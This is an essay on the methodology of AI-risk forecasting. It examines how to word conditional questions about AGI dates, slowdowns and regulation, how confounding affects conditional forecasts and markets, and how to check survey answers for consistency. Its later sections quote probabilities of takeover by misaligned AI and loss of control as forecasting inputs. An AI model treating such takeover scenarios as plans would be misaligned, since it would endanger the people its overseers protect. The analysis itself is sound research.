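AGI in 2030, extinction by 2100: 1 − 0.995^70 = 30%

AGI in 2069, extinction by 2100: 1 − 0.995^31 = 14%

AGI in either year, extinction within 20 years: 1 − 0.995^20 = 10%

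With the fixed end date, early AGI looks twice as dangerous as late AGI, even though the yearly risk is the same. Asking about a fixed period after AGI arrives removes the difference.

The surveys of AI researchers suggest that asking about an interval after HLMI can also keep changes in timelines from affecting the answer. Respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 20% and 80% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. These questions weren't about catastrophe, and respondents' preference for round numbers may have helped keep the medians the same. But the gap between 20% and 80% shows that a short interval would miss most of the probability the researchers gave to a speed-up.

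The drawback of setting a deadline as an interval after AGI is that someone has to decide when AGI arrived. A dispute over whether it arrived in 2031 or 2034 would move the deadline by three years.

The outcome needs to be worded as carefully as its date. One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% to AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment. Another group gave 10% to the same result caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this result, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Adding a deadline had less effect, as a third group that considered only the next 100 years also gave a median of 5%.

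Defining a catastrophe by a list of harms treated as equivalent creates another ambiguity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the deaths, financial losses and political harms they counted as catastrophes may not be equally bad, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Two experts who agree about a policy's effects could therefore report different reductions in risk because one was thinking about deaths and the other about money. A count of deaths is clearer, though it leaves out some terrible outcomes.

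### Three meanings of a slowdown

Two people told to assume that AI development slows down could imagine very different policies, as proposals from 2026 show. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development in the United States and outlaw superintelligence. Congress has not passed it. An enforced international halt, such as the five-year pause in *AI 2040*, would go further, because it would also bind China and require the two countries to check on each other.

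Gan's model roughly shows how much the choice could matter. The simplified formula that gave a 39% risk after a one-year pause gives 66% after a single 90-day wait and less than 1% after five years. Two forecasters who fully accepted this invented scenario could therefore answer 66% and less than 1% when told to assume "a slowdown". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is harder to place on this scale because it would bind only one country, and in Gan's model limiting only the leader can raise the overall risk.

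A question also has to specify whether the condition is only that governments adopt a measure or also that developers comply with it. If the condition is three years of compliance, respondents can leave out the risk of cheating or collapse, and their forecasts will apply only to a pause that worked.

### When "no binding regulation" is already false

The assumption that there are no binding rules for AI is no longer literally true. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law also takes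 effect at the start of 2027, but its requirement for annual independent audits doesn't begin until 2028.

A forecaster told to assume "no binding regulation" might imagine that Congress or the courts have removed these laws. Another might assume that the laws remain but nothing is added to them. A third might ignore them, because requiring developers to publish a framework is very different from letting a government stop a dangerous model. To prevent these different readings, the question needs a dated list of the laws that stay in force. It should also be clear from the list whether duties that start later, such as the Illinois audits, are included.

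The Delphi study's "business as usual" scenario had a similar gap. The experts answered shortly before California's SB 53 came into force, so each had to decide whether the law counted as an existing practice or an additional measure.

### How much detail to give

A vague condition leaves people to imagine different policies. Saeri and colleagues accepted this drawback when they kept their scenarios short to avoid anchoring the experts. But every detail added to make a condition more precise also makes it less likely to occur. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a slowdown by 2030, a 50% chance that it would include China, and a 50% chance that a slowdown with China would last three years. The full condition then has only a 10% chance, and a question about it will probably never resolve. Long descriptions also take effort to absorb. The scenarios in one LEAP question ran to more than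 three pages, and a respondent could easily have forgotten the question by the end.

A sensible compromise is to specify the few details that affect the risk most, then ask forecasters what else they had in mind. For a slowdown, those details are who has to slow down, for how long, and whether they comply. If the Delphi experts had also listed the policies they pictured, readers could see whether those who imagined stronger measures expected a larger fall in risk.

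### When people answer a different question

That long LEAP question led to a dispute in November 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the best match. Readers objected on an online forum that a forecast of how the panel will vote isn't the probability of a scenario.

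The two can differ a lot. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and who expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share of the vote this expert expects is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%

An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 28% of the panel to misjudge it, would give the same answer. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The first expert should say 28% if the reward depends on the squared error, but 15% if it depends on the absolute error. At least one panellist later said they had misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes forecasts of a vote with ordinary probabilities.

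Within about a month, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something to score. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but the survey could also have asked for the probability of each scenario.

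Critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. It had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered slower worlds, and that some people had complained instead that the slow scenario had already happened. This kind of disagreement would be worse in a conditional question, because people who can't agree whether a scenario describes the present won't all imagine the same world when told to assume it.

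A survey of the public that the Institute published in 2023 with the tournament results found an even larger effect. One of the tournament's organisers describes it in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Members of the public first gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. The Institute then showed people from the same group the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before, and the median for all causes fell to 1 in 15 million.

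The examples may have lowered the answers. When the Institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" without having any number in mind. But percentages may also have raised the original answers, since people rarely use them for anything below 1%. The Institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

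At the time of the interview, the Institute had not tried this on superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups are more used to small probabilities, so their answers would probably change much less. But the public's original 2% lay between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so even a plausible-looking answer may change with the format. Until someone runs the test, comparing a conditional forecast with a headline forecast in the same format is safer than relying on either figure alone.

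### Three model questions

The first example fixes the date of AGI:

> Suppose the first AI system able to do 95% of the paid work people do on computers, as well as a typical professional and at no greater cost, is built between 2031 and 2035. What is the probability that, within 20 years after it is built, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control?

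Limiting the condition to computer work excludes robotics, so people don't have to judge whether a machine can do physical jobs such as plumbing. The system counts as soon as it exists, even if its developer keeps it secret. The five-year window limits the range of AGI dates people have to average over, and the 20-year interval gives early and late AGI the same time to do harm. Asking the same people about 2036 to 2040 would show how much more dangerous they think earlier AGI would be. The question doesn't specify a policy response, so the instructions should tell people to use their own expectations of what governments will do.

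For a slowdown, a calendar date works better than an interval:

> Suppose that by the end of 2029 the United States and China ban training any AI model with more computing power than the largest model trained before the ban, inspect each other's data centres, and both comply for at least three years. What is the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2050, and what is the probability by the end of 2100?

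A pause helps partly by delaying AGI, and an interval that started with AGI would hide this benefit. The two end dates help to show whether people expect the pause to prevent a catastrophe or only postpone it. Inspectors can observe computing power more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Sarma and colleagues warn that limits on computing power are crude, because computing power alone doesn't determine capability and developers can design around a threshold. The condition therefore describes compliance with the ban, and respondents still have to judge how much it would slow AI down. The same people should also answer for a world in which the two countries make no such agreement.

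The last example replaces "no binding regulation" with something that could happen:

> Suppose that from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2030, no new law takes effect in the United States, the European Union or China that lets a government stop the training or release of an AI model on safety grounds. The laws on the attached list stay in force, including any of their duties that begin later. What is the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2050, and what is the probability that it does so by the end of 2100?

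The attached list would include SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, along with the rules in force in Europe and China. A condition that ruled out all new laws would almost certainly not be met, since a minor reporting rule in one American state would violate it. The condition therefore covers only powers to stop a model, which are also the powers most likely to matter in an emergency. Companies can still restrain themselves, and respondents have to judge how much they would. Governments can also act after 2030, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 may reasonably give almost the same answer as they would without the condition.

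## Does assuming early AGI or a slowdown leave everything else unchanged?

Forecasters can infer a lot about the rest of the world from a condition, even a precisely worded one. If countries have agreed to slow AI development, something probably persuaded them to. If AGI has arrived early, some method must have worked sooner than most people expected. A careful forecaster accounts for these inferences, so the difference between their forecasts with and without a slowdown may be larger or smaller than the slowdown's own effect.

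In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight uses vitamin D to illustrate the problem. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials, which remove those differences, suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death a little.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, introduced a notation for this distinction. P(death | high vitamin D) is the chance of death for someone who has a high level. P(death | do(high vitamin D)) is the chance of death if somebody raises the level, whatever it would otherwise have been. Setting a condition this way is called an intervention.

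Similarly, P(catastrophe | slowdown) is the risk once we learn that a slowdown has happened, and P(catastrophe | do(slowdown)) is the risk if someone imposes a slowdown on the world as it is. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement needs the second figure, but most conditional questions are about the first.

### When a scare comes first

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a warning incident, in which an AI system does serious damage and frightens governments. The chance of a slowdown is 50% if there is an incident and 5% if there isn't. The risk figures below are invented, and they assume that a slowdown always helps and that an incident is a sign of dangerous technology.

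| Warning incident | Slowdown | Chance of the combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 3.5% | 6% |
| No | No | 66.5% | 10% |

Risk given a slowdown: (15 × 25% + 3.5 × 6%) / 18.5 = about 21%

Risk given no slowdown: (15 × 40% + 66.5 × 10%) / 81.5 = about 16%

The risk is 21% with a slowdown and 16% without one, even though slowing down cuts the risk by about two-fifths whether or not there has been an incident. This happens because the risk is higher after an incident, and 81% of the slowdowns follow one, compared with 18% of the cases without a slowdown. A reader who saw only the 21% and the 16% might conclude that slowdowns increase the risk.

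If somebody imposed a slowdown, or prevented one, the chance of an incident would stay at 30%:

Risk if someone imposes a slowdown: 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 6% = about 12%

Risk if someone prevents a slowdown: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

This calculation is correct only if the incident comes before the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the risk.

The interviews for the conditional-tree study produced a real question with this problem. One expert imagined a major AI disaster that led the United States, China and other countries to cooperate closely on alignment. The resolvable version that McCaslin and colleagues published covers only the cooperation. It resolves positively if, by 2050, there is an international body that promotes AI standards and checks compliance with them, includes the United States and China, has a budget of at least $20 million, and has leaders who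 understand the existential risks. Because the question leaves out the disaster, a forecaster would have to guess how likely it was that one had happened. The question did not reach the main survey, so we don't know how much this omission would have affected the answers.

The bias can also go in the other direction. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the 11 September 2001 attacks did, before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause by then. He thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that are already safer, because warning shots and a later AGI would make both a pause and successful alignment more likely.

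This view can be illustrated by swapping the risks in the table, so that the worlds with an incident are the safer ones. The risk is then about 10% given a slowdown and 34% given none, a difference of 24 percentage points, but imposing a slowdown would reduce the risk by only 12 points, from 31% to 19%. The plain conditional forecasts now make the slowdown look twice as effective as it is. Two forecasters could therefore agree that a slowdown cuts the risk by about two-fifths and still disagree about whether news of a slowdown should make them more worried.

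This reasoning also affects Alexander's overall probability of doom. He put it at 20% before he considered a pause realistic, and he still does, partly because he expects pauses mostly where they are less needed and partly because he thinks a pause would mainly postpone the danger. If a pause removed all the danger and were equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, a 40% chance of one would lower his estimate to 12%.

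### What early AGI reveals about how it was built

An early date for AGI is evidence about how it was built. If AGI arrives in the next few years, developers will probably have built it from something like today's language models, which Alexander describes as "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". If AGI takes decades, it is more likely to need a new approach, which might be harder to control.

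Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will come eventually and thinks there is a 50% chance that today's methods will be enough. The forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if they are enough, and a 20% chance if new methods are needed.

| | Risk if AGI comes by 2035 | Risk if AGI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods are enough | 15% | 10% |
| AGI needs new methods | 30% | 20% |

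Risk given AGI by 2035: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%

Risk given later AGI: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

The two conditional forecasts are identical, even though this person thinks early arrival makes a catastrophe 1.5 times as likely under either method. If the date could change without changing the chance that today's methods are enough, the risk would be 22.5% for early AGI and 15% for late AGI. Someone who distrusts language models might reverse the rows, and the same calculation would then exaggerate the danger of an early date.

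The date is also evidence about computing power, though what it implies is less clear. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. If AGI arrived despite such a shortage, it might need less computing power than most people thought, and many companies and countries could soon build their own. Alternatively, one company might have built it by buying most of the available chips, which would leave that company with few rivals and a lot of power. A forecaster told only to assume AGI by 2030 has to weigh both possibilities.

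Early AGI would leave safety researchers less time. That is a consequence of the date, so any estimate of an early date's effect should include it. But AGI might also come early because developers had skipped safety tests. Their haste would then be a cause of both the early date and the danger, so the estimate should exclude it.

Nobody can set the date of AGI directly, so P(catastrophe | do(AGI by 2035)) is rather vague. A government could bring AGI forward by paying for more data centres, and a company could do so by dropping its safety tests or publishing a better algorithm. Each of these would change the risk by a different amount. A slowdown is easier to treat as an intervention because governments could decide on one.

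One question in the tree study shows how far forecasters' inferences can stray from what a question's author had in mind. It asked about extinction if there were no aligned AGI by 2070. That condition sounds like bad news, and the six experts who answered multiplied their forecasts by 1.5 on average. The eight superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8, and it was the only question in the set that made them less worried on average.

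McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have pictured a world with no AGI at all. Such a world satisfies the condition, which holds unless some AI system scores highly on an academic exam and a programming test, passes the best alignment tests and convinces leading safety researchers that it is truly aligned. A world full of dangerous AI also satisfies it.

For example, suppose a superforecaster thought there was a two-in-three chance that "no aligned AGI" meant no AGI, and that the risk would then be zero. To reach an average of 0.8 times the headline, this person would have to put the risk from unaligned AGI at 2.4 times the headline:

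0.8 = 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2.4

So someone who thinks failed alignment would more than double the danger could still give an answer that makes alignment seem irrelevant. The figure of 0.8 averages only eight people's answers, and they weren't asked what they had imagined, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Forecasters would probably answer the question differently today. Its exam and programming test are easy by 2026 standards, so they would have less reason to interpret it as describing a world without capable AI. The condition in a question about failed alignment should state that a highly capable system exists and that researchers don't consider it aligned.

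### How dates and policies overlap

In the first invented example of dates and policies, the risk was 4% given a slowdown and 17.6% given no slowdown. The share of that difference caused by the slowdown depends on why slowdowns and late AGI tend to occur together.

If slowdowns are more common with late AGI only because governments have longer to negotiate, imposing one wouldn't change the date. The chance of AGI by 2035 would stay at 50%, and the risk would be:

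With a slowdown: 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 2% = 5%

Without one: 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 8% = 16%

If the correlation exists only because slowdowns delay AGI, the delay is part of a slowdown's effect, and the full effect is the difference between the plain conditional forecasts of 4% and 17.6%. The same answers are therefore consistent with a reduction of 11 or 13.6 percentage points, and choosing between them requires the forecaster to explain the correlation.

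Asking people to assume both a slowdown and AGI by 2035 creates a new problem. Suppose countries have a 70% chance of complying with an agreed slowdown and a 30% chance of cheating, and AGI arrives by 2035 in 10% of the cases where they comply and 50% of those where they cheat. If AGI arrives by 2035 despite the agreement, the chance that somebody cheated rises from 30% to 68%. Fixing the date therefore mostly selects the slowdowns that failed, and it removes the benefit of delay from those that worked.

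A date forecast can also depend on a policy assumption that isn't stated in the question. Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. According to a footnote, these dates assume no international pause on AI research and no disaster such as a nuclear war. He gives a pause a 40% chance, though it might come only after AGI, so his unconditional dates might be considerably later.

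Regulation then enters his forecast for when people will widely use AGI. He gives a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to, and regulation accounts for almost all of his probability that it will take longer. For a forecaster with these beliefs, assuming that AI does half of knowledge work by 2040 would be evidence that governments had regulated it lightly, while assuming only that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by then would be much weaker evidence.

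### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

The fullest debate about this problem concerns betting markets. In a conditional market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an outcome occurs, and they get their money back if a specified condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that the prices of these contracts could advise decision-makers, and he later called government guided by them "futarchy". Under futarchy, a country might adopt an AI slowdown if traders gave a lower chance of catastrophe with it than without it.

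*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay by the blogger Anders_H, argued that these prices are not causal estimates and could lead a society that relied on them to make the wrong decision. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* later gave an example that closely resembles the warning incident. Rising emissions could cause frightening weather, which would make voters demand a climate treaty. Traders might then correctly bet that emissions are more likely to rise if the treaty passes, even if the treaty has no effect on emissions.

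Hidden motives can have the same effect. In 2022, prices on a play-money market implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thought the danger of clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft probably explained the gap. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

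Promising to follow the market prices, so that leaders' motives no longer matter, isn't enough to avoid this. Dynomight shows why with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Although coin A is the better choice, a trader should pay more for coin B, because the trader will win if other people discover that B always lands heads, and will get a refund if they discover that it always lands tails and its price collapses.

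Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve this as long as a low final price cancels the bets. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if the bets stood, but disagree about how good the option would be in cases where the bets were cancelled. They would expect the same return and pay the same price, so no one could tell from the price which of them was right about the option overall.

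In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes Dynomight's account of Bolton Bailey's experiment with the coin market. The truth about coin B came out 24 hours before the market closed. Until then, traders priced B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads, but the prices were right by the close.

Dynomight replied with a version in which the error could last until the decision. Each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Each is therefore equally likely to happen first. If B trades higher until the truth comes out, its fair price is the chance that it lands heads given that the organiser flips it:

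Chance that the organiser flips B: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 59% = 79.5%

Chance that the organiser flips B and it lands heads: 59%

Fair price: 59 / 79.5 = about 74 cents

Coin B therefore trades well above coin A's 60 cents, and if the market closes before the truth becomes known, the organiser flips the worse coin.

Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone decides after that. Organisers can avoid this order by announcing the time of a decision just beforehand and by allowing trades from people who know what the decision-makers know. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can open a market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson, who says he has discussed the problem since 1999, regards it as avoidable in practice.

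The remaining dispute is mostly about how often real decisions can meet these requirements. A forecast made in 2026 about an AI slowdown by 2030 clearly fails them, because an incident before then could change governments' minds. A market held in the week before a treaty vote would do much better. But officials might have secret intelligence about a rival's AI systems, and Hanson's solution would require people with access to that intelligence to bet. Dynomight still favours more conditional markets, provided people treat the prices as sceptically as they would an observational study.

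### Ways to ask about a policy's effect

Some of these remedies also work in surveys. One is to describe the world just before the decision and ask for the risk with and without the policy. In the warning-incident example, the question might state that no incident has happened, and the forecaster would answer 6% with a slowdown and 10% without. This resembles Hanson's late market, and it prevents forecasters from inferring from the slowdown that an incident came first.

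However, forecasters can still learn from the decision itself. Dynomight describes a company whose new owner is rumoured to hate its chief executive and want to ruin the company out of spite. If the executive loses the job next month, the rumour is probably true, and the share price will probably fall even if the executive was terrible. Similarly, a government that signs a treaty when the public isn't alarmed may know something the public doesn't.

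Dynomight suggests removing this clue by sometimes making the decision at random, depending on the roll of a 20-sided die. On 19 of the 20 results, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. On the other, the bets stand and a coin toss determines the decision. Because the coin toss is unrelated to any hidden motive, the prices should estimate the effect of the decision. But traders have little reason to correct a bad price in a market that rarely settles, and no government would sign or reject a worldwide AI treaty on a coin toss.

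In a survey the coin toss can be imaginary, which makes it much cheaper. A question about a slowdown could combine it with a description of the world beforehand:

> Suppose that on 1 January 2029 no AI incident has killed more than 1,000 people, and the United States and China have agreed on the text of a treaty to halt the largest training runs for three years. They toss a coin to decide whether to sign. What is the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2100 if they sign, and what is it if they don't?

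The weakness of this approach is that a slowdown may work because of the events that led to it. Frightened governments are more likely to enforce a treaty than governments that signed because of a coin toss. Alexander's forecast for a pause negotiated today has this weakness. He imagines the US government "magically changing" its mind, without the warning shots that might persuade it, and gives the talks a 15% chance of producing a well-designed pause. He still expects the same administration to handle the negotiations badly. That is a reasonable way to answer a question about an intervention, but a real pause would probably begin in more favourable conditions.

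Close votes are a more natural source of chance. Dynomight reports that Hanson suggested a presidential election market that counts only if the result is nearly even, so that luck largely decides the winner. A question about AI could similarly assume that the US Senate approved or rejected a treaty by one or two votes. But the closeness itself may matter, since the next Senate could easily undermine a treaty that barely passed.

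The remaining option is to include the confounding event in the condition. Forecasters would give the risk with and without a slowdown, first assuming an incident and then assuming none. These are the four risks in the earlier table. For each policy, an analyst would then average the two risks using the overall 30% chance of an incident, which gives 12% with a slowdown and 19% without. Using the 81% chance of an incident given a slowdown would reproduce the misleading 21%.

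Dynomight dislikes this method for the same reason that many people distrust statistical controls. The questions need to include everything that affects both the policy and the outcome, but nothing that the policy changes. For a treaty signed in 2029, an incident in 2028 is a suitable control, but an incident "by 2035" isn't, because the treaty may have prevented it. Each extra yes-or-no control doubles the number of questions. With three, such as an earlier incident, a small American lead and a method that scales easily, each person would have to give 16 risk estimates, as many as in the superforecasters' full tree.

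For a slowdown, the most practical choice is probably to describe two or three starting points and ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the slowdown happens in each. Their answers would show whether they expect the policy to work better after a scare, which a single average would not show. Forecasters would still have to imagine a decision being made in a way that nobody would make it, and there is little evidence about how well people can do that.

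### When the plain conditional is the right forecast

Some planners, such as an insurer or a small country outside the negotiations, cannot decide whether the United States and China slow down, but need to know how risky a future with a slowdown would be, whatever effect the slowdown itself has. If they are planning now for such a future, 21% is the correct risk to use in the warning-incident example, because most of those futures include an incident. Once the slowdown happens, they will probably know whether there was an incident, and should replace the 21% with 25% if there was or 6% if there wasn't.

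The plain conditional is also the right one to use for warning signs. Rising revenue from deep learning can be useful evidence of danger even if taxing it away wouldn't make anyone safer. The tree study's results can therefore help people decide what to watch, but they don't show which events governments should try to prevent.

Finally, only the plain conditionals add up to a headline probability. In the warning-incident example, a slowdown has an 18.5% chance, so the law of total probability gives:

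0.185 × 21.4% + 0.815 × 15.5% = 16.6%

Putting the risks from imposing and preventing a slowdown into the same formula gives 17.6%, which differs from this forecaster's headline estimate. If some respondents took "assume a slowdown" to mean learning that one happens and others took it to mean imposing one, their answers could fail this test even though each person had reasoned correctly about the question as they understood it.

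## Are people's answers consistent with one another?

A forecaster who reads every question as its author intended can still give answers that contradict each other. By the law of total probability, a headline includes the risk from worlds where the condition holds and the risk from worlds where it doesn't. The second part can't be negative, so the first sets a minimum:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(condition) × P(catastrophe | condition)

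Suppose someone gives a 2% overall probability of AI catastrophe, a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. The last two answers imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe (0.5 × 10%), so the overall probability can't be 2%. At least one of the three answers has to change, but the rule doesn't determine which. The table gives the smallest change to each answer that would make all three consistent if the other two stayed the same.

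| Answer to change | If there is no risk without AGI by 2070 | If the risk without AGI by 2070 is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, now 2% | Raise to 5% | Raise to 5.5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070, now 50% | Lower to 20% | Lower to 11% |
| Risk given AGI, now 10% | Lower to 4% | Lower to 3% |

These repairs imply very different beliefs. Raising the headline forecast implies that the forecaster is more worried than they first said. Lowering the chance of AGI implies that they are sceptical about timing, and lowering the conditional risk implies that they are optimistic about safety. Anybody who chooses a repair for the forecaster is therefore guessing at what the conditional question was meant to reveal.

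The headline risk also has a maximum, because the risk if the condition isn't met can't exceed 100%. If a person gives AGI a 90% chance and puts the risk given AGI at 20%, their headline risk can't be above 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100% = 28%. This limit rarely matters for people who think catastrophe is unlikely, but it can matter for people who are very worried.

### How the tree survey checked its answers

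In the conditional-tree study, McCaslin and colleagues built the minimum into their survey software. When someone's answers to a question broke the rule, the software asked them once to revise. If the revised answers still broke it, the team contacted the person after the survey and asked for another revision.

According to the study's list of limitations, the forecasters "often initially struggled" to give coherent answers, but the list doesn't include how many failed or which answers they changed. No other survey of AI risk seems to have published a failure rate either. In the interviews before the survey, one interviewee's probabilities were incoherent, so the team left out three events when it averaged how much each suggested event would raise the interviewees' forecasts.

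The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, and later wrote that they should have. Their 10% threshold for suggested events allows a crude check, because an event with a 10% chance can't raise the risk more than tenfold. Smaller contradictions can't be detected this way.

Respondents may not have been able to fix inconsistent answers by changing their headline forecast. The survey opened by asking for their own headline forecast and, from superforecasters, a guess at the experts' headline. According to a footnote, respondents couldn't revise "this forecast" later in the survey. If "this forecast" meant their own headline, anyone who failed the test could become consistent only by lowering the chance of the event or the risk given the event, even if the headline was the answer they trusted least.

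The survey also never asked for the risk if the event didn't happen. The team calculated it from the other three answers, so it always agreed with them. The superforecaster who found administrative disempowerment so informative gave it a 0.5% chance and raised their 0.1% headline to 10% if it happened, which implied about 0.05% if it didn't. But would this person really have halved their estimate because something they considered a 1-in-200 possibility failed to occur? If they had instead answered 0.1%, the four answers would have clashed:

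0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 0.1% = 0.15%, not 0.1%

If the person then raised the headline forecast to 0.15% to make the answers consistent, the question's value would fall from 25% of the maximum to about 15%. This answer put disempowerment at the top of the superforecasters' list for 2030, so asking the missing question could have changed the study's results.

Checking one event at a time leaves another gap. For example, a person with a headline forecast of 1% might give each of two events that can't both happen a 10% chance, and put the risk at 8% after either. Each event contributes 0.8%, which is consistent with the headline forecast, but together they contribute 1.6%, which exceeds it. The later survey of sixteen scenarios closed both gaps because it asked for the risk in every combination of events, including the one where none happened.

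### Good Judgment's 1% and 6%

Good Judgment's superforecasters put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1% by 2070 when they assessed Carlsmith's six steps. In the added questions, they gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance and put the risk from losing control of it at 6% by 2200. Those two answers set a minimum for the overall risk by 2200:

0.40 × 6% = 2.4%

This estimate and the 1% have different end dates, so they could be consistent despite appearing to conflict. Both could be right if the forecasters expected most of the harm after 2070, perhaps because AGI would arrive in the 2060s and take decades to cause a disaster. Checking whether they are consistent would require the forecasters' headline probability of the same outcome by 2200, which none of the added questions covered.

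The outcomes differ too. The last of the six steps asks whether permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and the median answer was 40%. The added question counted any drastic reduction in humanity's potential through loss of control. A forecaster who thought all permanent disempowerment met that description would leave out the last step, which raises the six-step estimate from 1% to 2.5% (1% / 0.4). So the difference in scope could explain the whole gap, even with no extra risk after 2070.

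The gap is harder to explain because the estimates also differ in the kind of AI they cover. Carlsmith's first step concerns advanced AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation, but need not be able to replace human workers. The superforecasters gave such systems an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI a 40% chance. The six steps therefore include some scenarios that the 2.4% leaves out. Carlsmith commented that the 80% and the 40% are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but left open whether they differ enough to justify forecasts so far apart.

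Carlsmith also pointed out that the superforecasters' answers to the six steps don't multiply to their overall estimate:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2%

The 0.2% is a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six steps together. Good Judgment had anticipated a gap like this, and its survey asked whether each forecaster's direct estimate differed from the product of their steps. People may forget to assume the earlier steps when they judge a later one, or may be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and either habit would make the product too low.

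Some of the recorded numbers also did not match the forecasters' explanations. The first version of the data listed one person as answering 0.01% to several questions. Carlsmith thought the written review supported only vaguer answers, such as "less than 0.5%", or no answer at all, and changed the public spreadsheet.

### Samotsvety's 38% and 25%

Another mistake is to compare a conditional forecast with an unconditional one as if both rested on the same assumptions. Samotsvety published a 38% probability of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070, along with a 25% probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. One article divided the second number by the first and concluded that takeover made up about two-thirds of the risk from AI. But only the 38% assumes that AGI arrives, so the chance that it never does lowers takeover's apparent share of the risk.

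The author of Samotsvety's summary pointed this out, and the writers agreed to correct it. The group had given transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100, so the correction first divides the takeover risk by that chance:

Takeover risk given transformative AI: 25% / 0.81 = 31%

Share of AI risk due to takeover: 31% / 38% = about four-fifths

For the five members who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, the same steps give 14% / 0.86 ≈ 16%, and 16% / 23% ≈ 70%.

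The corrected figures are still rough. They assume that a takeover by 2100 requires transformative AI, and they divide a risk that is conditional on transformative AI by 2100 by one that is conditional on AGI by 2070. The 25% also assumes that no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI, so it isn't quite a headline probability.

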